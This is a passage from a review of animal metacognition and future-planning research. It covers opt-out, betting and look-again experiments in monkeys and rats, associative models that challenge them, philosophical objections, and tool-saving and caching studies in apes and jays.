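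Hampton's monkeys were trained extensively on one kind of test. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) address the criticism that animals with such training might learn by association to decline the difficult trials. One way to answer this criticism is to change the task and see whether the monkeys immediately decline the right trials in the new version.

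*Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, a thesis on what appears to be the same experiment, describes six monkeys that had to remember which of four locations contained a preferred food. On some trials, they could decline the test for a guaranteed but less preferred reward. They were more accurate when they had this option than when they did not. The monkeys then used the option appropriately in three new conditions, two that weakened their memory and one that strengthened it.

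The condition that strengthened memory tests an explanation the no-picture probes left open, that monkeys decline whenever a trial seems strange. A monkey doing this would have declined more often in every new condition, including the one that made remembering easier. However, the design is weaker than Hampton's in that the opt-out was available at the same time as the test, so response competition could contribute to the result.

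### Betting after the answer

An experimenter can also avoid response competition by asking for a judgment after the test. In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006) let rhesus monkeys bet on answers they had just given. In the memory version, a monkey saw six pictures one after another, then nine pictures together, and had to touch the only one of the nine that had been among the six. Before it found out whether it was right, it chose between two bets. The risky bet won three tokens if the answer was correct and lost three if it was wrong, while the safe bet always won one. The monkeys could exchange tokens for food.

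With these payoffs (R = 3, L = 3 and s = 1), the threshold for declining is (1 + 3) / (3 + 3), or two thirds, so a monkey should take the risky bet only if it is at least twice as likely to be right as wrong. A monkey that was guessing would be right one time in nine, so it should always take the safe bet. The monkeys took the risky bet more often after correct answers than after errors.

The monkeys had learned to bet on perceptual tasks. They then bet appropriately from the start on a new perceptual task, and later on the memory task. A monkey that had only learned which lines or shapes to bet on would have had to start again with lists of photographs. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error.

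A monkey that bets after answering can use the experience of answering as a cue. Kornell and colleagues found that slow responses were associated with both errors and safe bets, so a monkey could follow a rule such as "bet safe after a slow answer". Hampton points out that this rule would transfer from perception to memory, because animals tend to answer slowly when they are wrong in both kinds of task. Immediate transfer therefore shows that the cue is general, but not that it is private. Hampton's experiment is better evidence of a private cue, because the monkeys chose before answering and could not use the speed of their answers. The betting experiment is stronger evidence that the cue is general.

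### Seven explanations for looking again

Animals can also show that they know when they lack information by looking for it. In 2001 Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in view of the subject and sometimes not. Children, chimpanzees and orangutans mostly bent down to look through the tubes when they had not seen where the food went, and chose at once when they had. Rhesus monkeys did the same in a 2004 experiment by Hampton and two colleagues. Response competition might also explain this behavior, since a monkey that knows where the food is will grab the tube before it does anything else.

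Benjamin Basile, Hampton and three colleagues compared seven explanations of this behaviour in 2015. They replaced the tubes with a computer task, in which a monkey studied a location or a photograph and could then either take the memory test immediately or look at the answer again first. Six of the explanations do not involve monitoring memory:

- The monkey reacts to its own hesitation.
- It has learned by rote which response to make on each type of trial.
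- It looks again because something it expected did not happen.
- The response to a remembered answer wins the competition with looking.
- It has a general habit of searching until it finds the answer.
- It keeps its body turned towards the right place, so that its posture does the remembering.

The seventh hypothesis is that the monkey monitors its memory and looks again when the memory is weak. In a series of experiments, Basile and colleagues found no support for the first six hypotheses and repeated support for the seventh. The monkeys chose to see the answer again when their memory was poor, whether it had weakened naturally or the experimenters had weakened it. The experiments also found limited evidence that the monkeys were sensitive to how easily a memory came to mind.

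This is the most systematic attempt in this literature to rule out the alternatives, and it reduces the chance that a single overlooked public cue explains all the results. But the experiments are not fully independent, because Hampton co-wrote most of the papers and some monkeys took part in several experiments. All eight monkeys in the opt-out experiment described next had already learned the look-again task, and three had experience with Templer and Hampton's food-location task. There is some evidence that monkeys get better at metacognitive tests with practice, so the results show what well-practised rhesus monkeys can do and are weaker evidence about untrained ones.

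### Deciding before or during the test

Most of these experiments differ in several ways, so it is difficult to tell how much the timing of the choice matters. Brown, Basile and colleagues varied only the timing in *Dissociation of memory signals for metamemory in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*. Eight monkeys studied one of four pictures and later had to find it among all four. In some sessions, they made a prospective choice, before the test pictures appeared. In the others, they made a concurrent choice, with the pictures in view but unresponsive to touch until they had decided.

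A correct answer earned two food pellets and declining earned one. Each session had 80 trials with a choice and 40 forced trials, and every monkey completed ten sessions of each type. To keep the monkeys from always or never declining, the experimenters adjusted how many touches it took to collect the guaranteed pellet. They made these changes only between sessions, so the changes could not affect which trials a monkey declined within a session.

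The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on forced tests, whether they chose before or during the test. The average gain in accuracy was 1.6 times its standard deviation across monkeys when they chose before the test, and 2.3 times when they chose during it. The gain was significantly larger when they chose during the test (p = 0.004), while accuracy on forced tests did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

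Brown and colleagues then repeated the comparison with eleven monkeys, which could look again instead of declining the test. They kept accuracy on forced tests near 60% by adjusting the delay, which ranged from 2 to 32 seconds across monkeys and tasks. The monkeys liked looking again so much that the experimenters had to make them touch the screen between 6 and 52 times to do it. The monkeys were again more accurate on tests they chose to take, and the gain was again larger when the test was in view.

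Brown and colleagues explain the difference using the two kinds of memory introduced in the first section. Before the test appears, a monkey can only check what it is holding in working memory. Once it sees the pictures, it can also notice which one seems most familiar. The monkeys took longer to make the concurrent choice, which is consistent with comparing the pictures. But Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the monkeys may have been looking for the picture they had already decided to touch.

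The concurrent condition also brings back the public cues that Hampton had removed. A monkey that can see the pictures may notice itself wavering between two of them, so the extra gain could come from hesitation rather than familiarity. The experiment was not designed to separate these. Hesitation over the pictures cannot explain the prospective gain, which was also substantial, so cues from the test display cannot fully explain why monkeys decline the right tests.

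Brown and colleagues accept that their monkeys probably learned, through ordinary reward, to associate one response with one mental state and another response with another. But they reject an account in which mental states play no part. On this view, the reward-history objection is right about how monkeys learn to decline the test but doesn't settle what they learn to respond to.

### Bets that did not change with difficulty

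If monkeys monitor their memories, they might make the same mistakes about them as people do. People tend to think they will remember words in a large font better than words in a small one, although font size doesn't affect their recall. Psychologists attribute this to fluency, or how easily a person takes in a stimulus. In 2017 Stephen Ferrigno, Kornell and Jessica Cantlon found a similar illusion in monkeys. According to Hampton's 2019 overview, the monkeys were more confident about high-contrast images than low-contrast ones, even though contrast did not affect their accuracy. Contrast is a public cue, so even monkeys that bet sensibly may rely partly on such cues, as people do.

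Beran and Friedlein (2025), in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, looked for such an effect in a larger group and did not find it. They started with 17 capuchins and 5 rhesus macaques, and 18 of the 22 passed the training. On each trial a monkey saw an image for one second, waited ten seconds, and tried to find the image among four. It placed its bet either right after the image disappeared or at the end of the delay. The researchers were interested in this timing because people judge their own learning more accurately after a short delay. A high bet brought four pellets for a correct answer or a 30-second timeout for an error, and a low bet brought two pellets or a 10-second timeout.

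The experimenters first varied the size of the images, which had a small effect on memory. On forced-bet trials, the monkeys were right 72.2% of the time with large images and 68.6% with small ones. The experimenters then mixed the original clip art with red pointed shapes that looked very similar to each other, which had a very large effect. The monkeys were right 75.9% of the time with clip art and 28.4% with the shapes, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

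The monkeys' bets did not follow either change. In the last phase, 12 of the 15 remaining monkeys, including all five macaques, bet high on at least 90% of trials, and two capuchins bet low on at least 90%. The exception was a capuchin called Nala, whose bets varied mainly according to when she placed them. She bet high on almost every trial when she bet after the delay, and on fewer than half when she bet before it.

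Beran and Friedlein conclude that this is a metacognitive limitation of both species, at least in this type of task. They favor the explanation that the monkeys could not remember an image and think about a bet at the same time, so they fell back on a fixed habit. The first phase provides some support for this, because the monkeys did slightly better when they had no choice of bet, but the difference disappeared in the later phases.

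The rewards suggest another explanation. In most of the earlier experiments, the safe option earned a reward even when the monkey had forgotten. Here the low bet earned food only for a correct answer, and half as much as the high bet. A monkey therefore always got more food per trial by betting high, and the only drawback was longer timeouts. The table shows what three strategies would earn over 100 trials (70 with clip art and 30 with shapes), assuming the accuracies from the last phase and 13 seconds per trial before any timeout.

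| Strategy | Pellets | Minutes in timeout | Pellets per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet high | 247 | 19 | 6.0 |
| Bet high on clip art, low on shapes | 230 | 12 | 6.8 |
| Always bet low | 123 | 6 | 4.4 |

Adjusting the bet earns a monkey fewer pellets per trial but about 13% more food per minute. To discover this advantage, a monkey would have to weigh pellets against waiting time over many trials. A monkey that paid more attention to pellets than to waiting time would always bet high, even when it knew it had forgotten the shape. Beran and Friedlein acknowledge that the reward amounts may have been the most salient part of the task to the monkeys, but they doubt that motivation was the problem, because timeouts of this length usually teach monkeys effectively.

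This explanation does not account for the two capuchins that always bet low and earned the least. The two bets kept the same positions on the screen throughout, so these monkeys may have had a favourite side. Their behaviour fits better with Beran and Friedlein's idea of a fixed habit. Either way, the experiment found no sign of monitoring in macaques, which often pass opt-out tests. This suggests that the result of such a test depends heavily on how the experimenter lets the animal express its doubt. In Beran and Friedlein's experience, it is much harder to get monkeys to bet on their own performance than to produce other metacognitive responses.

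## Rats that declined a timing test, and what declining proves

Rhesus monkeys often pass opt-out tests, and pigeons have mostly failed them. In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal reported that rats can pass too. A year later Smith's group published a simple model that produced the same results without self-monitoring, and Crystal came to doubt that his experiment had shown metacognition. The dispute affects other species too, because the rats had met the standard that researchers then applied to all of them.

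### Six pellets, three pellets or none

Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, describes how he and Foote adapted Hampton's memory experiment, replacing the pictures with sounds. A trial had three steps:

1. The rat hears a burst of noise that lasts between 2 and 8 seconds.
2. Two holes light up. The rat pokes its nose into one to take the test or into the other to decline it.
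3. If the rat takes the test, two levers slide out. One is correct after a short noise and the other after a long one.

The noises had eight durations, each about 22% longer than the one before. The four up to 3.62 seconds counted as short and the four from 4.42 seconds upwards counted as long, so the noises closest to the boundary were the hardest to classify. A correct answer earned six food pellets, an error earned nothing, and declining earned three. On a third of the trials only the first hole lit up, so the rat had to take the test.

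The rats declined more often as the noise's duration got closer to the middle of the range. Their accuracy also fell towards the middle, and it fell more steeply on tests they were forced to take than on tests they chose to take. Researchers usually require both patterns as evidence of metacognition.

Only three rats produced this pattern. The other five did not use the option to decline, according to *Metacognition in the rat (n.)* (2022), a blog post critical of the study. The post also reports that accuracy on the difficult forced tests was only about 50%, which is what a rat would score by guessing.

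### What the payoffs rewarded

With R = 6, L = 0 and s = 3, the threshold for declining is 3 / 6, or 0.5. A rat that guesses between two levers is right half the time, so it earns three pellets on average, the same as it would get by declining. If it has even a slight idea of the answer, it earns more on average by choosing a lever. Never declining is therefore the best policy for a rat that cares only about average food, so the five rats that never declined gave no evidence that they lacked metacognition.

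The three rats that did decline need a different explanation. The obvious one is risk aversion, which raises the threshold above 0.5 and so makes declining sensible on the hardest tests.

Risk aversion cannot explain everything the rats did, however. In the blog post's example, one rat passed more than 95% of the easy tests when it had to take them, yet declined at least half of them when it had the choice. A test with a 95% chance of success earns 5.7 pellets on average, while declining earns three. To prefer the three certain pellets, the rat would have to value six pellets only about 5% more than three.

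The post proposes that the rats had simply learned to press one lever after a short noise, press the other after a long one, and decline after a medium one of about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds. They would then have declined an easy test whenever they mistook a short noise for a medium one. The capuchins' failure to decline doesn't count against this explanation, because a rat that declined after a medium noise always got three pellets, while the capuchins got nothing. But occasional mistakes would explain only occasional declining, and this rat declined easy tests at least half the time.

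### The response-strength model

Smith, Beran, Couchman and Coutinho published their model in *The comparative study of metacognition* (2008). It belongs to the same family as the learning models in the section on perceptual thresholds, where an example showed why a simple learner declines most often near the boundary. The model can also explain why accuracy is higher on chosen tests. To see how, number the rats' eight durations from 1 to 8 and follow the model with some invented values:

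1. Each lever response is strongest at its own end of the range and weakens exponentially towards the other end. "Short" has a strength of 1 at level 1 and loses 30% with each step, so it falls to 0.49 at level 3 and 0.34 at level 4. "Long" is the mirror image, starting from level 8.
2. Declining has earned three pellets after every kind of noise, so it has the same strength everywhere, say 0.4.
3. Hearing is imprecise. A noise sounds like its true level on 40% of trials. It sounds one level too short on 25% and one too long on another 25%. On 5% it sounds two levels too short, and on 5% two levels too long.
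4. The strongest response at the perceived level wins. On forced tests declining is unavailable, so the stronger lever response wins.

Declining is the strongest response only when the noise sounds like level 4 or 5, where both lever responses are weaker than 0.4. The results for the four short noises follow, and those for the long noises mirror them.

| Noise | Declined | Correct on forced tests | Correct on chosen tests |
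|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 s | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.44 s | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.97 s | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| 3.62 s | 65% | 70% | 86% |

The simulated rat does no monitoring, yet it declines harder tests more often and is more accurate on tests it chooses than on tests it is forced to take, and this gap in accuracy grows with difficulty.

This model also produces the advantage among noises of exactly the same length. The first section recommended comparing trials with the same delay, because a subject that only times the delay loses its advantage there, but that comparison cannot rule out this model. Two noises of 3.62 seconds can seem different in length to the rat, and it declines the ones that seem close to the boundary, which are also the ones it is most likely to misjudge. Someone with a stopwatch could not predict which trials these are, so the rat is using a private cue. But that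 cue is how long the noise seemed, which is information about the noise. An experimenter who rules out every public cue still has to show that the remaining private cue concerns the animal's knowledge.

The model can also reproduce the rat that declined easy tests. If the strength of declining rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the simulated rat declines 70% of the 2.44-second noises, although it gets all of them right on forced tests. A strong general habit of declining would produce this behavior, and it explains the pattern better than the blog post's medium category does. This is only a plausible reading, though, because the pattern comes from a single rat.

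### Which experiments the model covers

Foote (2010), in *Play It Again*, concludes from the model that researchers cannot know what a result proves until they work out what a simpler process would produce in the same experiment.

Crystal thinks the model applies well beyond rats. For Hampton's monkeys, he replaces the perceived length of a noise with the strength of a fading memory. The tendency to take the test weakens as the memory fades, while the attraction of declining stays the same, so after a long delay the monkey declines. It also declines when it has seen no picture, because it has no memory to support taking the test.

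This extension is less damaging to Hampton than it first seems. His monkeys chose before the test pictures appeared, so the model works only if the strength of the memory directly affects the choice to take the test. Hampton also thinks the monkeys' choices depended on the strength of their memories, so the two sides largely agree about the cause of the behaviour and disagree about whether to call it metacognition.

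Crystal also applies the model to the experiments with deferred feedback and those in which declining earned nothing. The latter are as hard to explain with this model as with Le Pelley's, and so is the effect of a second task on macaques' "uncertain" responses.

Smith's group also took the model as a warning against rewarding animals for declining. In *Reinforcement and Metacognition*, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) disagree, arguing that a reward need not invalidate an otherwise convincing demonstration, and that animals will not choose at all unless the payoffs give them a reason to.

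The same researchers built an alternative called the behavioural-economic model. As Jozefowiez and colleagues explain, it assumes only that perception is noisy and that the animal chooses whichever response has had the best results when the stimulus seemed as it does now. Suppose a noise sounds to the rat like one for which "short" has been correct 60% of the time. Pressing that lever has earned 3.6 pellets on average. A rat that values food by its square root rates this at 0.6 × √6, or 1.47, and the three guaranteed pellets for declining at √3, or 1.73, so it declines. At 80% correct, pressing the lever is worth 1.96, so the rat takes the test.

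This model improves on the response-strength model in that the three pellets determine the value of declining, so the modeller can't choose it freely. But the modeller can still adjust the rat's attitude to risk, and without some risk aversion, a rat in the model has no reason to decline. According to Jozefowiez and colleagues, the model meets both of the usual criteria in most of the published tasks.

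### Two models, one curve

Smith helped create the 2008 model, but he rejects the conclusion that others drew from it. In *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015) fitted two models, each with two adjustable numbers, to about 3,000 trials by a macaque called Murph. Murph judged boxes of pixels as sparse or dense and could decline to answer. In the associative model, declining had a constant strength. In the metacognitive model, the monkey set two confidence limits and declined whenever a box seemed to fall between them.

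Both models matched the monkey's behaviour closely, with the associative model missing his response rates by 0.019 on average and the metacognitive model by 0.014. The researchers then used the metacognitive model to simulate 17 animals, ranging from one that never declined to one that declined very freely, and fitted the associative model to each. Widening the gap between the confidence limits in the metacognitive model had the same effect as raising the strength of declining in the associative model, so the two models described the same curve in different terms.

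Crystal could accept this and keep his position, because he, like Le Pelley, only needs a model that can produce the results without metacognition. Crystal and Foote (2009) add that the burden of proof lies with the more complex explanation, a principle known in animal psychology as Morgan's canon. Smith and his co-authors dispute which explanation is more complex. Sceptics have proposed aversion to particular stimuli in one experiment, slow responses in another and the animal's wavering in a third, while a single ability to detect uncertainty would explain all three results.

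That reply is stronger for macaques than for rats. Macaques have passed tests of perception, memory and number, and it would be a large coincidence if they had learned a separate cue for each. The three rats passed one test on one range of sounds, which a single learned habit is enough to explain. The reply has a weakness even for macaques, because Subias and colleagues report that monkeys' judgments of their own performance are more consistent within one kind of task than between tasks. This suggests that they may monitor perception and memory separately.

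Foote tried to settle the question for rats with a new design. After the noise, a rat sometimes had to take the test, sometimes had to hear the noise again, and sometimes could choose between the two. If rats know when they are performing badly, those that choose to hear a difficult noise again should mostly be in a poor state. Rats made to hear it again should be in a mix of good and poor states, so they should be more accurate on the test that follows. Foote found this pattern and reported that the response-strength model did not predict it.

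Templer (2019) is unconvinced by the published version of the experiment because fewer than half the rats showed the difference, the rats did not ask for more repeats on difficult trials, and they might have learned to associate intermediate durations with declining. Her own group (Templer, Lee and Preston) instead gave nine rats a memory test with four odours, and the rats were more accurate when they chose to take it than when they had to. An odour has no intermediate duration, so the three-category explanation does not apply. A model with a fading memory still applies, for the same reasons as with Hampton's monkeys.

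### Is estimating risk enough?

So far the question has been whether animals respond to their own uncertainty or only to a stimulus. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that even an animal that always declines at the right moment may have no metacognition. He distinguishes first-order states, which are about the world, from states about one's own beliefs. One way to set out his argument is as follows:

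1. An animal has metacognition only if it represents its own mental states.
2. To decline at the right times, it needs some internal state that is stronger when failure is more likely and that makes the safe option more attractive.
3. An estimate of risk is such a state. It represents taking the test as a bad bet, which is a fact about an action and its likely outcome.
4. An animal can estimate risk without representing that it has forgotten something or is unsure.
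5. Declining at the right times is therefore no evidence that the animal represents its own mental states.

The obvious objection is that the monkey's estimate of risk must have depended on its memory. The delay never changed in the first part of Hampton's experiment, so nothing outside the monkey made one test riskier than another, and what differed was its memory. Carruthers can grant this, because a state can depend on memory without being about memory. For example, tiredness may make a busy road look more dangerous to you even if you haven't noticed that you are tired.

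The argument is valid, and its strength depends mostly on the first premise. The first section defines metacognition as monitoring a cognitive state and using the result. Someone who accepts that definition can say that an estimate of risk that follows the strength of a memory is already monitoring. Carruthers also requires the animal to represent the memory as its own memory. No pattern of declining could show this, because a good estimate of risk would produce the same pattern.

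Attitude to risk does affect whether animals decline. Subias and colleagues cite a later experiment with capuchins, which had hardly ever declined in the pixel task. When the experimenters changed the rewards, the capuchins declined more of the trials they were likely to fail, although still not many. This result fits Carruthers's account, but it also fits the view that the animals notice their uncertainty and act on it only when the rewards make that worthwhile.

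### Looking into tubes

Carruthers explains the search for information similarly. In the tube task from the previous section, apes and macaques bend down to look for hidden food mostly when they have not seen where it went. On his account, ignorance makes an animal curious about the food or the tube, and curiosity makes it look. The animal does not have to think that it lacks knowledge, just as a person can turn towards a strange noise without first thinking "I do not know what that is".

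The results that Subias and colleagues review rule out many simpler explanations. When experimenters shook the right tube so that the food rattled, apes that could use the sound looked less often, so they were not just searching until they saw food. When experimenters made looking harder, great apes cut back on unnecessary looks but still checked when they had not seen the food being hidden. Capuchins cut back equally whether or not they had seen it hidden, as an animal with a fixed habit of looking would.

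Better food also helps to test response competition. If an ape looks only because no tube attracts it strongly enough, a better reward should make it grab sooner and look less. Instead, apes offered better food looked unnecessarily more often, though Subias and colleagues warn that this may only mean that apes enjoy looking at good food.

Another experiment gave chimpanzees conflicting views of the same rewards. The chimpanzees first chose between two boxes, one holding a larger reward. The experimenters then turned the boxes to show windows with lenses that made the rewards look bigger or smaller. If the new view contradicted their first choice, the chimpanzees peeked in from above before choosing again. Five-year-old children did the same, but three-year-olds did not.

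None of these findings rules out curiosity as an explanation. A curious animal can weigh its curiosity against the effort of bending down, and a box whose contents seem to have changed size would make it curious. The tube task requires much less training than opt-out tests, so learned habits are less likely to explain the results. But it is no better as a reply to Carruthers, who accepts that the animal is ignorant and that its ignorance causes it to look.

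### Being uncertain and knowing it

The psychologist Josef Perner has described the general problem behind both examples, which is that an animal can be uncertain without knowing it. A rat that has just heard a 3.62-second noise may be drawn weakly to both levers. It is then uncertain, and the response-strength model shows that this alone can be enough to make it decline. To know that it is uncertain, the rat would need another state that represents the first one. Perner thinks that behaviour can hardly distinguish the two, since either state could lead the animal to decline.

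One reply is that there is something in between. Subias and colleagues distinguish declarative metacognition, in which a person applies concepts such as "belief" to herself, from procedural metacognition, which works through feelings of knowing, uncertainty or confidence. For example, the feeling that a name is on the tip of your tongue carries information about your memory and keeps you searching, but you need no theory of memory to have it. Defenders of procedural metacognition think animals may have such feelings without any concept of a mind.

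Carruthers and a co-author question whether this should be called metacognition at all. That disagreement is partly about words and partly about facts. The brain may have a separate process that evaluates how well a perception or memory is working, or declining may result directly from weak primary responses.

### Disrupting confidence but not accuracy

If a separate process evaluates memory or perception, researchers should be able to disturb it without disturbing the memory or perception itself. Subias and colleagues review several monkey experiments that seem to have done this. Temporarily deactivating certain regions of the frontal cortex made monkeys worse at judging their own memories after a test, but did not change their performance on the test. Other researchers disrupted the upper part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, and the monkeys' confidence judgments got worse although they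 did the primary task as accurately as before.

In one of these experiments, the monkeys relied on how quickly they had answered only when the experimenters had disrupted their prefrontal cortex. They appear to have switched to this cue from their own behaviour after losing access to a better one.

In a further experiment, researchers used magnetic pulses to weaken a monkey's memory, and the monkey still declined appropriately. Subias and colleagues take this to rule out external cues, since nothing on the screen showed which memories had been weakened. But the evidence comes from one animal, and a monkey might learn to recognise how the pulse feels.

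The frontal experiments are a serious problem for the view that an animal declines simply because both primary responses are weak. On that view, a monkey whose primary responses are unchanged should judge its confidence as well as before. A defender of the response-strength model could say that the disruption changed the strength of the decline response, but this would mainly change how often the monkey chose the safe option. It would not explain why the monkey became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

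The same experiments are much weaker evidence against Carruthers. A separate process that estimates risk could also be in the frontal cortex, and damage to it would also spoil a monkey's bets while leaving its memory intact. The experiments therefore support Perner's two-part picture insofar as being in a state and evaluating it are separable in monkeys. They do not show whether the evaluation represents the monkey's own mind or how likely a bet is to succeed. No comparable evidence supports the claim about rats.

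### When monitoring is worth its cost

In *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, Watson (2024) simulates evolution to investigate why some animals fail to show that they can estimate their chances of success, even though such an estimate seems useful. Each simulated animal faces 100 opt-out tests in its lifetime. Declining always earns a reward of 1, success earns a larger reward R, and failure earns nothing. The animal's chance of success varies from one test to the next.

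Animals inherit two traits. The first is a bias B, between −1 and 1, towards taking or declining every test. The second is metacognition M, between 0 and 1, which determines how accurately the animal estimates its chance of success. The estimate comes from a normal distribution centred on the true chance, with a standard deviation of 1 − M, so an animal with M = 1 is always right. It adds its bias to the estimate and takes the test if

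(estimate + B) × R > 1.

An animal's fitness at the end of its life is the sum of its payoffs minus c × M, where c sets how much fitness it loses by maintaining the brain tissue for metacognition. Animals with higher fitness leave more offspring, and small mutations change both traits between generations. Watson tried four values of c from 5 to 20, four rewards from 1.5 to 4, three average chances of success and five levels of variability.

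Metacognition evolved under two conditions. The first was a test whose difficulty varied widely, where no fixed habit could do well. The second, which favoured metacognition more strongly, was a test that was usually too hard but offered a very large reward. Here metacognition often evolved even when difficulty varied little, because it let the animal recognise the rare occasions when it could earn that reward.

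A calculation from Watson's assumptions shows why. In both rows of the table below, an animal with no metacognition earns 100 on average, whether it takes every test or declines them all. The other columns show how much more a perfect monitor would earn over its life, before any deduction for its metacognition.

| Average chance of success and reward | Difficulty varies widely | Difficulty varies little |
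|---|---|---|
| 50%, reward of 2 | 32 | 9 |
| 25%, reward of 4 | 51 | 15 |

With a cost of 20, perfect monitoring is worthwhile only when difficulty varies widely. With a cost of 10, it is also worthwhile on the hard, well-rewarded test when difficulty varies little, because a larger reward makes each correct decision to take the test more valuable.

When difficulty was nearly constant, evolution mostly produced a simple bias towards taking easy tests and declining hard ones. When tests were easy and offered large rewards, a moderate level of metacognition evolved alongside a bias towards taking them, but selection for metacognition was weak. Watson suggests that this combination may describe capuchins, which tolerate risk and rarely decline tests. This is speculative, since the model includes no facts about how capuchins live.

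Foote and Crystal's test meets neither of the conditions that favour metacognition. Taking a test was never worse on average than declining it, so even a rat that monitored itself perfectly would have earned nothing extra and had no reason to use that ability.

Watson assumes that opt-out tests can measure metacognition and sets aside the dispute over associative learning. Watson also notes that the results would probably be the same if the animals were estimating the size of the reward instead of their own chance of success. Natural selection in the model favours animals with accurate estimates, whether the estimates are about the animal or the food.

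## Scrub-jays, apes and ravens that prepared for a later need

An animal in an opt-out test gets the result of its choice within seconds. In a future-planning task, it has to prepare for a need that will arise hours later, for example by saving a tool or hiding food. Scrub-jays, apes and ravens appeared to do this in four experiments published between 2006 and 2017. As with the opt-out tests, critics objected that past rewards could have taught the animals which choice to make.

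### The spoon test

The psychologist Endel Tulving based the spoon test on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. She has no use for a spoon in bed and nothing in the room reminds her of one, so she must be acting on what she expects to happen later. In a spoon test, the subject likewise has to pick an object that will be useful only later.

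Tulving was interested in mental time travel, which means reliving past events and imagining future ones as if one were there. People can also plan without it. You might pack an umbrella because rain is forecast, without picturing yourself getting wet. Psychologists call this semantic prospection, and it can lead to the same choice as mental time travel.

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, animals cannot act for a need they do not feel at the time. A person who has just eaten a large dinner can still buy food for breakfast. Under the hypothesis, an animal stores food because it has an inborn urge to store or wants food now, never because it expects to be hungry tomorrow.

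A clean test of planning therefore has four requirements:

1. The action is new, so that neither an inborn routine nor earlier training can explain it.
2. The action brings no benefit at the time.
3. There is a delay before the action pays off, and the animal cannot see the later situation when it chooses.
4. The later need differs from the current one. Only this requirement tests the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

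### Scrub-jays and the missing breakfast

The 2007 experiment by Caroline Raby and colleagues comes closest to meeting all four. Scrub-jays cache surplus food, hiding it to recover later. On six consecutive days, each bird spent the first two hours of the morning in one of two compartments, one that always provided breakfast and one that never did. For the rest of the day the bird had plenty of food, but only in powdered form, so it could not cache any.

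On the sixth evening, the birds unexpectedly received whole items and had access to both compartments. The review *Time in mind* reports that they hid an average of 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. They therefore put about three quarters of the food where they would need it if they woke up there. With eight birds, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. In a second experiment, each compartment provided a different food for breakfast, and the jays preferred to hide in each compartment the food that it did not provide.

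The jays had eaten, so they were preparing for a hunger they did not yet feel. They also had only one chance to cache. In other caching experiments the birds hid and recovered food several times, so a jay that recovered a useful item could have remembered hiding it and become more likely to do the same again. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, call this the mnemonic association hypothesis. It requires a good memory for past events but no thought of future ones. It cannot explain the breakfast experiment, because the birds had never recovered anything from the compartments.

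Two experiments tested the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly. The experimenters first fed jays one food until the birds lost interest in it. The jays still preferred to cache that food if it was going to be unavailable later. However, they had several caching sessions, so learning from the first recovery could explain this preference. Suddendorf and Corballis, as summarised in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, also dispute that scrub-jays preferred to store the food they would later want more.

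The main rival explanation of the breakfast experiment comes from Sara Shettleworth, who also ran the pigeon experiments described earlier. Jays may tend to hide each food where they have not usually found it. This spreads the food out, so a thief that raids one place cannot take everything. American crows show a similar tendency in the wild. Observers never saw them hide walnuts near the trees the nuts came from, and the crows carried some up to 2 kilometres away. A jay with this habit would put food in the compartment without breakfast, and would add to each compartment whichever food that compartment had lacked, even if it did not expect to wake up in either.

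Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which a planner and a bird with this habit would do opposite things. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in turn over nine days, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. A bird that began with peanuts in compartment A had the following experience:

| Compartment | Food on its three visits | Food due on the next visit | A planner hides | A bird that spreads food hides |
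|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | Macadamias | Peanuts | Macadamias |
| B | Macadamias, peanuts, macadamias | Peanuts | Macadamias | Peanuts |
| C | Peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | Macadamias | Peanuts | Macadamias |

The six jays did neither. The researchers compared 13 statistical models of the caches. The most probable, at 99.7%, was one in which each bird had a favourite food and ignored the compartments. A second experiment used a simpler pattern, with one food that was either present or absent. The most probable model there, at 72%, was one in which the birds spread their caches evenly, compared with 16% for the habit and 0.2% for planning.

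This is weak evidence against Raby's result. In the first experiment, one of the six jays hid nothing and another hid a single item. Amodio and colleagues also used a different species, shorter visits and a food supply that changed every day, which a wild jay would rarely encounter. They acknowledge that their design could have missed all but very large effects, and call for other researchers to repeat both studies. Until someone does, the breakfast experiment is good evidence that scrub-jays put food where they will need it, but does not establish that they do so because they expect to need it.

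### Apes that saved tools

Caching specialists may have inborn rules about where to put food, so researchers also wanted evidence from behaviour that no species has evolved to perform. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested bonobos and orangutans in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They first taught the apes to get fruit from an apparatus with a tool. A test trial then had four steps:

1. The ape enters the test room, where a barrier blocks the apparatus. It can choose among one suitable tool and three unsuitable objects.
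2. The experimenters send it to a waiting room. It can take an object along.
3. They clear away everything it has left behind.
4. An hour later the ape returns and finds the apparatus open. It can get the fruit only if it has brought the right tool back.

Three bonobos and three orangutans each did this 16 times. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that they succeeded on 7 trials on average, with one ape succeeding on 15 and another on 2. An ape that picked an object at random and always brought it back would average 4 successes. It would score 7 or more about 8% of the time, so a score of 7 from one animal would not be convincing, but a score of 15 is almost certainly not luck. The best bonobo and the best orangutan then did the task with a 14-hour overnight delay and brought the right tool about half the time.

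In a third experiment the apes needed a hook instead of a tube, and they chose it without seeing the apparatus. The fourth experiment was a control for simple reward learning. New apes got a reward for coming back with the hook, but they did not use it as a tool. If the earlier apes had carried the hook only because they were rewarded for it, the new apes should have learned to carry it too. They brought it on only 2 of 16 trials, and Mulcahy and Call concluded that the earlier apes had planned.

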